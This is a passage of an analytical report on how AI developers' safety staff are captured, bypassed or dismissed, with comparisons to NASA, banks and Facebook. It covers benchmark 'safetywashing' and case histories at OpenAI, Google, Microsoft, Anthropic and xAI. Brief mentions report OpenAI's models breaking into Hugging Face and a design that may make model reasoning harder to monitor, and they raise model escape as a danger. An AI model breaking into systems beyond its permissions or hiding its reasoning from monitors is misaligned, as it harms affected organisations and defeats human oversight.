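At AI companies, equity can create a similar dependence without any pressure from a manager. OpenAI's head of preparedness, for example, receives shares whose value partly depends on successful launches. Those shares would also lose value if a model caused a scandal, so equity gives safety staff a reason to prevent harm that would hurt the company, but much less reason to prevent harm that nobody could trace back to the company.

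### Getting used to a danger

NASA's engineers had seen O-ring damage on earlier shuttle flights. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* explains that they added heat-resistant putty, the shuttles kept coming back, and NASA came to regard the problem as an acceptable risk. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance", in which people depart from a safety standard, nothing terrible happens, and the departure becomes the new standard.

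After Challenger, NASA created a safety office whose leader reported directly to the head of the agency. In 2003, foam that broke off during launch fatally damaged the shuttle Columbia. Foam had struck shuttles before. A few days after the accident, the program manager held up a large piece and said, "We were comfortable with it." Vaughan points out that someone in the same job could have said this about the O-rings before 1986. The new reporting line had not stopped people from getting used to a hazard, and NASA gave its engineers a separate technical authority only after the second accident.

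In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, Vaughan uses the Challenger launch decision to dispute the idea that punishment deters organizational misconduct. That idea assumes that people weigh the consequences of breaking a rule, and leaves out how their surroundings shape what they consider normal. The threat of punishment would not deter a manager who sincerely thinks that O-ring damage is routine, because that manager does not believe that accepting the damage is wrong.

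An AI safety team could drift in the same way. Suppose testers get past a model's safeguards in 2 percent of attempts, and the team accepts that. The next model's rate is 2.5 percent, which the team calls similar. After six increases of that size, the rate is 5 percent, though no one has approved a large increase. OpenAI's comparison of GPT-6.1 Astra with the previous model worked because the new one was clearly worse. To catch a gradual decline, a company would also need to compare each model with a fixed limit or with a model from several years earlier.

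### Banks that hired risk officers and took more risk

In the early 2000s many American banks created the post of chief risk officer, partly to satisfy regulators. *The Hazards of Expert Control* (Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, 2017) examined how the banks' holdings of derivatives changed. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or a borrower's ability to repay.

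The study covered the 157 largest banks from 1995 to 2010, according to a University of Toronto news release. Banks with a chief risk officer were substantially more likely to use newer, riskier derivatives, such as swaps and credit derivatives, but not older types, such as futures. This difference helps rule out the simplest alternative explanation, that banks with risk officers just traded more derivatives overall, because such banks should have held more of both types.

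Pernell and colleagues suggest two explanations. The first is that risk managers began to promise higher profits for a given amount of risk, because their influence had declined during the 1990s boom, when few executives worried about disaster. New derivatives fitted that promise. The second is "organizational licensing", in which managers on the trading desks police their own risks less because the bank has appointed someone else to do it. A trader who would once have rejected a doubtful contract may now assume that the risk officer will catch it if it is too dangerous.

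The first explanation should worry AI safety staff, who often justify their work in similar terms. Kate, an ethics worker whom Ali and colleagues interviewed, told product teams she was there to help them make a better product. That may be the only way to be included in their discussions. But someone who repeats it for years, and whose managers reward improvements to the product, may stop raising problems whose fixes would only delay the product or make it worse.

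The banking results have other possible explanations. A bank that already planned to buy complicated derivatives would have good reason to hire an expert first. Investors may also have pressed the same banks both to appoint risk officers and to take riskier positions. Banks can use derivatives to protect themselves against losses, so larger holdings don't always mean more danger. Many Canadian banks also appointed risk officers before the 2008 crisis but didn't get into nearly as much trouble. Pernell calls this a puzzle and asks whether Canadian risk officers had different goals or stricter supervision.

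*Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) addresses the problem that banks choose whether to hire a risk officer by using a 2010 law, the Dodd-Frank Act, which required banks with at least $50 billion in assets to have one. The researchers compared changes in risk at banks that had to create the post with changes at banks that already had it. They also compared banks just above the size threshold with banks just below it. They measured risk by how much a bank's share price moved from day to day and by its average loss on the worst 5 percent of days.

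The first comparison gave weak evidence that risk officers increased risk, and the second showed no effect. Bank risk fell after the law passed, but the researchers couldn't attribute the fall to the new posts.

This doesn't refute Pernell and colleagues, who studied an earlier period and the derivatives themselves. By the time of the second study, risk officers had largely turned away from the riskiest derivatives. Together the two studies give fairly good evidence that creating the post doesn't by itself make a bank safer, and weaker evidence that it makes a bank more dangerous. Balasubramanyan and colleagues also cite earlier research in which strong, independent risk management did limit banks' risks, so what powers the post has may matter more than whether a bank has one.

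An AI developer that appoints a new head of safety could check for organizational licensing by comparing how many hazards capability researchers report on their own initiative in the six months before and after the appointment. A fall in reports would suggest licensing if outside testers were still finding as many problems as before.

### Facebook's policy team

At Facebook, integrity staff worked on problems such as misinformation and polarization, and often had to persuade the policy team to accept their proposals. *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (Horwitz and Seetharaman, The Wall Street Journal, 2020) describes several disputes. One proposal would have reduced the spread of content favored by unusually active users, who tended to be more partisan. Joel Kaplan, who led the policy team, objected that it could hurt harmless enthusiasts, such as a Girl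 Scout troop promoting its cookies. The dispute went to Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, who approved the change but told staff to weaken it by 80 percent.

Facebook's policy team was itself in a boundary role. It helped decide the platform's rules and also managed the company's relations with governments and politicians. A rule that affected one party's supporters more than the other's would make those relations harder to manage. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, later called this combination of duties a core problem at the company.

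Kaplan said he had approved some of the changes and that, when he blocked others, he was trying to make the process more rigorous. That aim is reasonable, since a change to what billions of people see can have effects its designers didn't expect. The published accounts also come largely from people who lost the arguments. To tell rigor from political convenience, one would need to know whether the policy team demanded as much evidence for changes that increased time spent on Facebook as for changes that reduced division.

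The integrity staff in these accounts kept making proposals that executives disliked, which suggests they had not been captured. There is a stronger case that the policy reviewers, who stood between the integrity staff and the decision, had been. An AI company could have the same problem if the people who review safety proposals also have to keep customers or governments happy.

### Safety tests that reward capability

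A safety team could also serve capability goals without anyone changing their mind, if its safety metrics improve whenever models become more capable. The team would then report progress at every release and rarely have a reason to object.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how many safety benchmarks, or standard tests, have this flaw. They gave 26 chat models 12 tests of general ability and combined the results into one capability score for each model. They ranked the models by that score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A positive correlation means that more capable models tend to score as safer, and a negative one means that they tend to score as less safe.

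| What the benchmark is meant to measure | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of ethical norms | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Giving answers people prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Resisting attacks written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −0.31 |
| Not just agreeing with the user | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −0.88 |

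Around half of the benchmarks correlated closely with general capability. TruthfulQA correlated with it more strongly than the capability tests typically did with one another, which was 0.68 on average.

The choice of formula can matter as much as the choice of benchmark. A well-calibrated model is right on about 70 percent of the answers to which it assigns 70 percent confidence. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, also rewards correct answers, so its correlation with accuracy on a language test was 0.96, compared with 0.20 for a measure that isolates calibration. A company that reported the Brier score could announce better calibration each time it released a more accurate model.

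Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting capability gains as safety gains. They suggest that companies do this for public relations, and that people assume research is about safety because a safety team produced it, but they did not test these explanations. A safety benchmark can be useful even if its scores correlate highly with general capability. A model that gives fewer false answers about medicine is safer for patients, even if it improved only because it became more capable overall. But a better score on such a benchmark is weak evidence of what the safety team added.

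In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks meant to measure the same safety concept often ranked the models quite differently. Accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, agreed more closely with results on reasoning tests than with results on other bias tests. Companies often report BBQ accuracy as their only measure of bias when they release a model, perhaps because the test is well known and easy to score. But BBQ accuracy can improve without the model becoming less biased.

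One of the AI agent benchmarks examined in *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) is R-Judge, in which a model judges whether records of an agent's actions are safe or unsafe. A program that answered "unsafe" every time would score 0.69 on the benchmark's main metric, higher than five of the 21 models tested. The models' scores on that metric had a correlation of 0.76 with their scores on a test of general knowledge. The correlation fell to 0.16 when Wang and colleagues counted only how often models recognized harmless records. The same answers can therefore make safety look closely tied to capability or almost unrelated to it, depending on how they are scored.

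All such correlations call for caution because they can change as more models are added. R-Judge and another benchmark appeared to have a strong negative correlation across seven models (−0.64), but it vanished across 18 (0.02). Ren and colleagues used a larger sample of 26 chat models, but several came from the same developers and all are now old.

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 covered only known risks with predefined triggers. Only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harm. A team that relies on tests of known risks may miss new dangers for reasons unrelated to its loyalty.

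These studies show that poor measures are widespread and would make capture easy to hide, but they don't show that any safety team has chosen a measure because it gave flattering results. It would be evidence of that if a team kept reporting a benchmark after its own staff found that it tracked capability, or dropped benchmarks mainly when they began to give bad results.

### Persuaded or captured?

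A safety researcher who joins a capability team may start out thinking that a model is dangerous and decide six months later that it isn't. The researcher may be right. Colleagues could have shown, for example, that several of the model's weapons plans that experts had judged workable would fail in a real laboratory. Such a change of mind doesn't by itself show capture, because a researcher can learn from colleagues and remain independent.

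People can honestly draw the wrong conclusion from evidence that someone else selected. Before the Challenger launch, engineers and managers looked at the temperatures of only those earlier flights that had O-ring damage, and saw no clear pattern. The commission that investigated the accident later added the flights without damage. Of 20 flights with the joint at 66 degrees Fahrenheit or warmer, only three had damage, while all four flights at 63 degrees or colder did. People who saw only the damaged flights had some reason to doubt that cold was the cause.

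The most useful check is therefore to have independent reviewers judge the same results from the complete evidence, as with disputed thresholds. Suppose a safety researcher has judged 20 borderline results, and the reviewers think ten of them should have delayed a release. A researcher whose mistakes go in both directions might clear three of those ten and object to three of the others. If the researcher instead clears six of the ten and objects to none of the others, all the mistakes favor the launch team. Twenty cases are too few to be certain, and the reviewers may be too cautious, so a company would need to collect such judgments over several years and compare many researchers.

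It would also help if researchers wrote down before a test what result would change their minds. A researcher persuaded by evidence should be able to point to the result that persuaded them, and should change back if a better test contradicts it. Capture is more likely if the researcher demands stronger proof only for bad news, or if changes of mind cluster in the weeks before launches. Timing alone could mislead, since companies also run most of their tests in those weeks. Comparing these researchers with staff who do similar work but hold no equity, or who don't report to the launch team's managers, would help separate the causes.

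The public evidence from AI developers doesn't allow any of these comparisons. Anthropic's clarifications of its AI research threshold could reflect either capture or good technical reasons. Nobody has shown that the prospect of other work at OpenAI affected the judgments of the Preparedness leaders who later changed jobs. The canceled release provides little evidence of how OpenAI's safety staff judge less clear-cut results. Outsiders usually see a company's final judgment and some of the test results, but not earlier drafts, who changed them, or what the safety researchers thought before talking to the launch team.

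## How are safety staff bypassed, underfunded or removed?

Unlike a captured safety researcher, who stops objecting, a sidelined one may object as strongly as ever, but too late or to people who can't act on the objection. Companies sideline safety staff in five main ways, though managers don't always intend the result: they ask for advice after making the decision, refuse the time or computing power the work needs, cut off access to information, break up the team, or dismiss the person.

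Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes a cycle that combines several of these. Executives initially prioritize a new safety or ethics team, but their enthusiasm fades, commercial pressure takes over, and the team gradually loses its funding. Some employees speak out. The company eliminates the team in a reorganization and announces that its work is now everyone's responsibility. Microsoft's and OpenAI's histories fit this cycle fairly well, but Google's does so less well.

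### Asking for advice after setting the date

OpenAI released its GPT-4o model in May 2024. In July, The Washington Post reported that the company's leaders had set the launch date in advance, which left safety staff about a week to test for catastrophic risks. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began. A spokesperson said the company had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. A member of the preparedness team told the newspaper that a week was enough to finish the tests, though it was not the best way to do them.

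These accounts are compatible. A week may be enough to run a fixed list of tests if every result is reassuring, but it leaves little time to investigate a surprising one. Anyone who wanted to investigate would have had to ask the leaders to give up their date. OpenAI did consult its safety staff, but in a way that made it hard for them to report a bad result.

Companies sometimes bypass safety staff by not consulting them. In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some Bing users in India without approval from a safety board it shared with OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the episode to The New York Times in June 2024. Microsoft first denied the account and later confirmed it.

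Microsoft and its ethics staff disagreed about whether it had followed their advice. Its Ethics and Society team had warned that Bing Image Creator, an image generator, could harm artists by imitating their styles, and suggested blocking requests that named living artists. The journalists Zoë Schiffer and Casey Newton reported in March 2023 that, according to former team members, Microsoft began releasing the tool without adopting the suggestion. Microsoft replied that it had changed the tool before launch to address the team's concerns. Both accounts may describe the same decision, because a company can make some changes in response to a memo and still reject its main proposal.

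### What happened to OpenAI's promised 20 percent

In July 2023 OpenAI created its Superalignment team to find ways to control AI systems much more capable than people. Chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led it. OpenAI promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years.

Both leaders left in May 2024, after Kokotajlo, William Saunders and Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had reportedly fired for leaking information (Fortune, 2024). Leike wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". He also said that OpenAI's safety culture had "taken a back seat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). People familiar with the team told the magazine that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips and had never come close to providing 20 percent.

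Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, first agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do. In August 2024, after senators asked about the promise, Altman said OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20 percent of its computing resources to safety efforts "across the entire company". OpenAI told the senators it had never meant the commitment for one team alone.

The two wordings can lead to very different amounts. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100,000 chips by July 2023 and had a million three years later. The original wording would commit 20,000 chips, or 2 percent of the later total, to the Superalignment effort. Altman's wording would commit 200,000 chips to safety, but anything the company classed as safety could use them. That might include monitoring, which OpenAI estimates adds about 20 percent to the computing needed to run a model. If monitoring counts, a company that monitored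 everything would already be using about a sixth of its computing for safety, even if researchers got no chips.

Monitoring is safety work, and it probably prevents more harm this year than most long-term research does. But the researchers OpenAI recruited in 2023 expected to study systems that didn't exist yet, and a general safety budget doesn't protect that research from being displaced by more urgent work. Long-term research can lose resources even if nobody decides to cut its funding. If researchers have to request chips for each experiment, a manager weighs each request against a product that has customers and a deadline. The experiment can usually wait another month, so the manager may turn it down every time.

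Testing time is another resource that can be cut. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test some new models, compared with about six months for GPT-4. OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. That may well be true of tests the company already knew how to run, but testers still need time to think of unfamiliar dangers.

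### Google locks out one of its ethics leads

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell co-led Google's Ethical AI team. In late 2020 a Google manager told Gebru to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the names of its Google authors. Gebru asked who had objected and why, and wrote that if Google wouldn't meet several conditions, she would agree on a date to leave. In December Google told her it accepted her resignation, effective immediately.

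Gebru said Google had fired her. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, said she had resigned, that her team had submitted the paper too late for a proper review, and that it ignored relevant research. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a protest. The paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, appeared in March 2021 and became one of the best-known works in the field. Its success suggests it was worth publishing, though Google's reviewers may still have had fair criticisms.

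Google locked Mitchell out of her corporate account in January 2021 and dismissed her in February. Axios reported that she had been using automated scripts to search her messages for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru. Google said a review found that she had violated its conduct and security rules several times, including by removing confidential documents and other employees' private data.

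For about five weeks, Mitchell was still formally a leader of the team but couldn't read its documents or email colleagues from her account. A company that suspects someone of copying private files has good reason to lock their account at once. But the lockout also keeps them out of every decision made during the investigation and away from the records they would need to defend themselves.

After removing two leaders of its ethics research, Google put the work under Marian Croak, an engineering vice president, who said in May 2021 that the company planned to double the staff to 200. This differs from the cycle Platformer described, in which the money disappears first. A larger team can still have less influence if its members have learned which papers cause trouble, and headcount doesn't show whether that happened.

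### Where the work goes when a team closes

Companies that close a safety or ethics team nearly always say the work will continue. The table shows where they said it would go.

| Team | Closed | Where the staff or work went | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics and Society, Microsoft | March 2023 | Many staff had moved to product teams months earlier | More people elsewhere now worked on responsible AI |
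| Responsible AI, Meta | November 2023 | Mostly to the generative AI product group | Staff would still support responsible AI across Meta |
| Superalignment, OpenAI | May 2024 | Other research teams | Closer integration with research |
| AGI Readiness, OpenAI | October 2024 | Several teams, including Mission Alignment | Its leader was leaving to do independent research |
| Mission Alignment, OpenAI | February 2026 | Other teams | Its research was "wrapping up" |

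Microsoft's explanation was accurate but left out the team's role. The company said in May 2023 that nearly 350 people worked on responsible AI, 129 of them full time. Closing Ethics and Society made little difference to that total, because the team had shrunk from about 30 people in 2020 to seven after a reorganization in October 2022. But the team had helped connect the people who wrote Microsoft's AI principles with the people who built its products, both of whom the company kept. The Office of Responsible AI wrote the principles, and former members of Ethics and Society told Schiffer and Newton that product staff often didn't know how to apply them. The team showed them how, and drafted rules where none existed.

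According to Schiffer and Newton, a Microsoft executive attributed the 2022 reorganization to heavy pressure from the company's leaders to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly. Translating between safety and product teams is slow, and a company in a hurry may be most tempted to cut that work when product teams have the most new material to understand.

Meta said its own change would bring staff closer to product development, much as OpenAI later said in defense of merging safety with research. The Information reported that most of the team would join the group building Meta's generative AI products, but it isn't clear from a transfer alone whether someone will keep the same duties.

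OpenAI's AGI Readiness team advised the company on whether it and the world were prepared for artificial general intelligence. The team's leader, Miles Brundage, wrote in October 2024 that neither was ready. He was leaving partly because OpenAI's prominence had made it hard to publish on every topic he considered important. The company said it supported his decision to leave. Brundage arranged to transfer some projects to Mission Alignment, a new team under Joshua Achiam.

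Sixteen months later, OpenAI dissolved Mission Alignment as well. Tech Brew (2026) describes it as a seven-person team tasked with keeping AGI true to OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity. Achiam, who became "chief futurist", said the team's research was ending. It is hard to see how the team's task could be finished before OpenAI has built AGI, though some projects do end and a company shouldn't keep a team just to avoid criticism.

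Reorganization can also remove an informal go-between. Fortune reported in October 2024 that Mira Murati often had to settle arguments between safety researchers and commercial staff while she was OpenAI's chief technology officer. When she left in September 2024, OpenAI could appoint other technical leaders, but both groups had to learn whether the new leaders would listen to them.

### Departures at Anthropic and xAI

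OpenAI accounts for many of the known cases, partly because it is the most closely watched AI company. At Anthropic, Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research, resigned in February 2026 and wrote in a public letter, "The world is in peril." 10News reports that he also described how hard it was to make sure an organization's principles governed its actions. Anthropic thanked Sharma for his work and told CNN that he had not been its head of safety or in charge of its wider safeguards.

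Sharma's letter is evidence of unease inside Anthropic, but not of sidelining. In the passages that drew attention, he did not allege that the company had rejected a finding or withheld resources. Another Anthropic researcher resigned in 2026 with dire warnings about where AI was heading. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models contributed to that decision. People can leave one company because of what happened at another, so it would be a mistake to count this resignation against Anthropic.

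Reports about xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, suggest that safety was sidelined. CNN reported in January 2026 that three people who led work on product safety or model behavior had left in the weeks before users started making sexualized pictures of real people with xAI's Grok chatbot. The following month, The Verge quoted a former employee who called safety "a dead org" at xAI. Musk replied that safety was everyone's job at his companies and that he did not want a separate department with no real power.

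Musk had a point about departments without power, as the experience of ethics staff at large technology companies shows, but making everyone responsible for safety doesn't solve that problem. If an engineer responsible for Grok's image tool also has to decide whether the tool is safe, no one else has the time or the duty to disagree. The xAI reports rely heavily on unnamed former employees, and CNN did not establish that the three leaders left over safety.

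### Misconduct or retaliation?

When a company dismisses a safety employee, the two sides often agree that the person shared or opened something but disagree about whether that was the real reason. Aschenbrenner's dismissal from OpenAI in April 2024 is an early example. He gave his account publicly that June, and the blogger thezvi relayed it in *OpenAI #8*. Aschenbrenner said OpenAI had fired him for sending three outside researchers a document on safety and security. He said he had removed sensitive material and thought such sharing was normal. He had earlier given board members a memo criticizing the company's security. OpenAI said his security concerns had not led to his dismissal and disputed many of his claims.

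Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive at OpenAI, lost her job in early 2026 after opposing the planned release of erotic content in ChatGPT, according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. OpenAI accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, an accusation she called "absolutely false". The timing suggests a connection but doesn't establish OpenAI's motive, because an employee who opposes a product can also commit misconduct.

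### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On October 1, 2026, three days after OpenAI dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dismissed three safety employees. The three, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, had all worked across groups.

Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risk of people losing control of AI. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. Balesni had also worked on that investigation, and was trying to get several AI companies to agree to keep their models' reasoning readable. Wang, a program manager, had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

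OpenAI parted ways with three researchers and told CBS News that an investigation had confirmed they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). A week later the three, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, published a letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, addressed to the board's Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and another advisory council. They also gave individual accounts, which differ.

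Korbak says OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI's head of safety told him in a meeting that the company no longer trusted him, and a security guard took his badge and walked him out. Korbak says nobody specified which messages were at fault or put the reason in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. According to the letter, OpenAI was still developing its policies during the investigation, and he tried to follow them as they stood.

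Balesni says OpenAI told him in his final call that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organizations. He took this to imply that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denies. According to the letter, he had coordinated the cross-company work with board members and senior executives, kept his managers informed, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He calls the stated reason for his firing a pretext. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that he believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety above its near-term corporate interests.

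In Wang's account, which does not involve METR, OpenAI's stated reason was that she had opened an executive's email. The company had given her access to the inbox to help with recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove her access, but the department did not. Messages for the executive appeared among her own, and she opened a sensitive one by accident. She says she told the executive within minutes and again asked IT to end her access.

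OpenAI denies punishing anyone for speaking up. In an October 9 statement, it said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that the three employees had broken clear policies. It told NPR that each had violated policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In a memo to staff the day before the letter appeared, an unnamed research leader wrote that OpenAI did not fire employees for raising concerns. The company also said it agreed with the three employees' recommendations to give outside assessors access, keep advanced models open to monitoring, and let staff discuss safety freely with outside experts.

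### What neither side has made public

OpenAI has not said which information the three mishandled, who received it or what harm it caused. It has described the cases mostly as a group, although two of the former employees describe disputes about outside contacts and the third describes an inbox. OpenAI told NPR that it found several violations by each person. If so, the three may have accurately reported what they were told but left out part of what the investigators found. They may also have described the incidents in the way most favorable to themselves.

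The clearest factual disagreement is about the rules. OpenAI calls its policies clear, while Korbak and colleagues say the company was writing them during the Hugging Face investigation. Comparing dated copies of the policies with Korbak's messages to METR would largely settle who is right in his case. METR declined to comment on the firings.

On September 1, The Information published an article about a technique in OpenAI's Astra model that might make its reasoning harder to monitor. Developers often check a model by reading the text in which it works through a problem, because a plan to cheat may appear there. If the model does more of this work in internal numbers, developers have less text to check. Korbak, Balesni and Wang deny leaking the story and say it damaged their attempt to get companies to limit such designs. They also describe rumors about a memo to the board, an allegation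 they say OpenAI never raised with them.

OpenAI's silence on the details is weak evidence either way. An employer may have good reasons to withhold them, such as other employees' privacy or the risk of a lawsuit. But OpenAI could show the evidence in confidence to someone independent and publish that person's conclusion. It would also help to know whether OpenAI has dismissed people in capability teams for similar breaches. If a capability researcher who carelessly shared product details with a supplier would have received only a warning, the confidentiality rules would not fully explain the firings.

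Some damage may follow even if OpenAI was right. Perrone and colleagues found that suppliers trust purchasing managers who can make decisions without asking permission each time, and an outside investigator probably needs a similar contact at an AI company. If METR asks which protections were switched off during a test, the contact can answer within the hour or pass the question to a lawyer. After October, a cautious employee will pass it to the lawyer, so the investigation will take longer and METR may learn only what it already knew to ask about.

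The jobs also create opportunities for misconduct. Someone who talks to outside investigators every day has many more chances to reveal too much than an engineer who never does, even if both are equally careful. A company that wants people in these jobs therefore has to tell them in advance what they may share and who can approve exceptions. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to do this.

The dismissals soon became a political issue. Koch (2026), a former employee of a frontier AI developer who now helps whistleblowers, argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that they showed the danger of relying on companies to regulate themselves. At the end of October, twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and to keep OpenAI's pause on new models until independent oversight was in place (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers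 and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). Neither the article nor the request provided new evidence about what the three had done.

### David Robinson and the comparison with nuclear power

Two days after the news of the firings, David Robinson announced his resignation from OpenAI in an essay for The Atlantic. He had led transparency work on the safety team, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). In three and a half years, he had overseen the safety reports for 12 launches. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), a secondhand account, notes that TechCrunch did not report any connection between his resignation and the firings.

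Robinson complained that OpenAI's way of working leaves too little room for care, though he did not claim that the company had sidelined him personally. OpenAI releases a model, looks for problems and improves the safeguards, a method it calls iterative deployment. Robinson argued that this trial and error "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures grow as models become more capable. A company can fix a chatbot that gives an embarrassing answer but can't undo a break-in at another company, and a later failure might be much worse. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that Robinson thinks AI laboratories should operate more like nuclear power plants.

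Before a nuclear plant starts up, its operator has to show the regulator that the plant could withstand a range of accidents, and that a second safeguard would work if the first failed. But when AI companies work by trial and error, a safety researcher often has to show that a model is dangerous before a launch team will wait. Most of the forms of sidelining would do less damage under the nuclear rule, because a launch team that consulted its safety staff too late, or gave them too little computing power, would not have the evidence it needed to go ahead.

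The comparison also has weaknesses. Nuclear engineers understand reactor physics well enough to list most of the ways a reactor could fail, whereas AI developers often discover new kinds of behavior only once many people use a model. A company that released nothing until it had ruled out every danger might learn more slowly about the dangers that matter. Nuclear operators have also learned from failure. In 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island, American operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants.

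These objections support small, closely watched releases more than rapid ones. For example, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra's strongest hacking abilities only to a small group of testers, which let the company learn from use while limiting the harm. Robinson's argument applies most strongly to dangers that even a limited release could cause, such as a model escaping its test environment.

The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports the departing leader's view that the main problem is culture rather than a missing rule. In nuclear power, culture and rules are hard to separate because an operator that loses its regulator's confidence can lose its license. In response to his essay, OpenAI said it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

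### How much can departures prove?

Public accounts from safety staff make AI companies look worse than they are, because people who leave a company and explain why in public are an unusual group. Staff who are content with their influence have less reason to write an open letter, and journalists have less reason to report on one if they do.

Another bias works in the opposite direction, because some people with serious complaints may have kept quiet for years, and the early record is probably missing their accounts. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize it, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned, as Kelsey Piper reported in Vox. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's equity, and it released former employees from the agreements.

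The number of departures can be more informative than the letters, given a baseline for comparison. In Fortune (2024), Kokotajlo estimated that OpenAI's staff working on AGI safety had fallen from about 30 to 16. If a fifth of employees normally leave each year, a group of 30 would lose about six, so losing 14 in several months is unlikely to be ordinary turnover. Kokotajlo suspected that many of those who left shared his view that the company was unprepared for AGI, and he described a "chilling effect" on research about AGI's risks, but he could not speak for all of them. OpenAI did not comment. People also tend to leave when close colleagues do, so a single quarrel among leaders could have caused several of the departures.

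AI companies also lose capability staff at high rates. A fair comparison would set the annual departure rate of safety researchers against that of equally senior capability researchers at the same company over the same months. It would also track where people went next. Leike and OpenAI cofounder John Schulman went to Anthropic, and Sutskever founded a company to build safe AI. Their departures weakened OpenAI's safety work but may have strengthened safety work elsewhere.

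In 2026, OpenAI canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of its safety researchers' findings, and in the same week it removed three safety employees. The company may have been willing to hear bad news about a model while becoming less willing to let staff discuss its work with outsiders. The two decisions may also have been unrelated.

It is easier to trace what happened to a closed team's work than to establish why the team was closed, because the work leaves records. A company could list every task the team was doing when it closed, name the new owner of each, and report a year later how many hours and how much computing power the work had received. Published research is a poor substitute for this information. Some of the Superalignment team's papers came out after the team closed in May 2024, but a paper that appears two months after a team closes mainly reflects work done while the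 team existed.

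## Which arrangements give the role real influence?

Companies and regulators have tried to make safety staff harder to ignore by changing whom they report to, who pays for their work, whether they can stop a launch, who hears an appeal, how easily the company can dismiss them and how long they stay in the post. Most of the evidence comes from banks, factories and spaceflight. Each arrangement also has a drawback, often that engineers tell safety staff less.

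### Rank and reporting line

Creating the post of chief risk officer did little by itself to make American banks safer, but the officer's standing may matter. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli (2013) scored the strength of risk management at more than 70 large US banking groups. A group scored higher if its chief risk officer was among the five best-paid executives or earned more relative to the chief executive. It also scored higher if the board's risk committee met often and included independent directors with finance experience.

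Groups with high scores before the 2008 crisis had fewer bad loans, smaller losses on their shares' worst days and better returns during it. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year was also associated with lower risk in the next. A cautious bank may both respect its risk officer and avoid bad loans, so these results don't show that raising the officer's pay would make a bank safer. Ellul and Yerramilli used statistical methods to adjust for such differences, but they couldn't assign powerful risk officers to banks at random.

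Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) found that, during the financial crisis, banks whose chief risk officer reported to the board had better share returns and return on equity than banks whose officer reported to the chief executive. Both measure what shareholders gained or lost, so a danger that falls mainly on outsiders, such as a weapons attack, might not affect either measure.

A separate reporting line can also cut people off from the work. Equifax's security chief didn't report to the executive who ran the computer systems, and her staff didn't learn that a critical flaw was still unpatched. An AI safety leader who reported to the board would need some other way to hear about training decisions, such as a seat in the capability teams' planning meetings.

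### Who chooses and pays the checker

The strongest evidence on money comes from an experiment with factories in Gujarat, India. The state required heavily polluting plants to have an outside auditor measure their emissions every year, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor. An auditor who reported high readings could expect to lose the customer.

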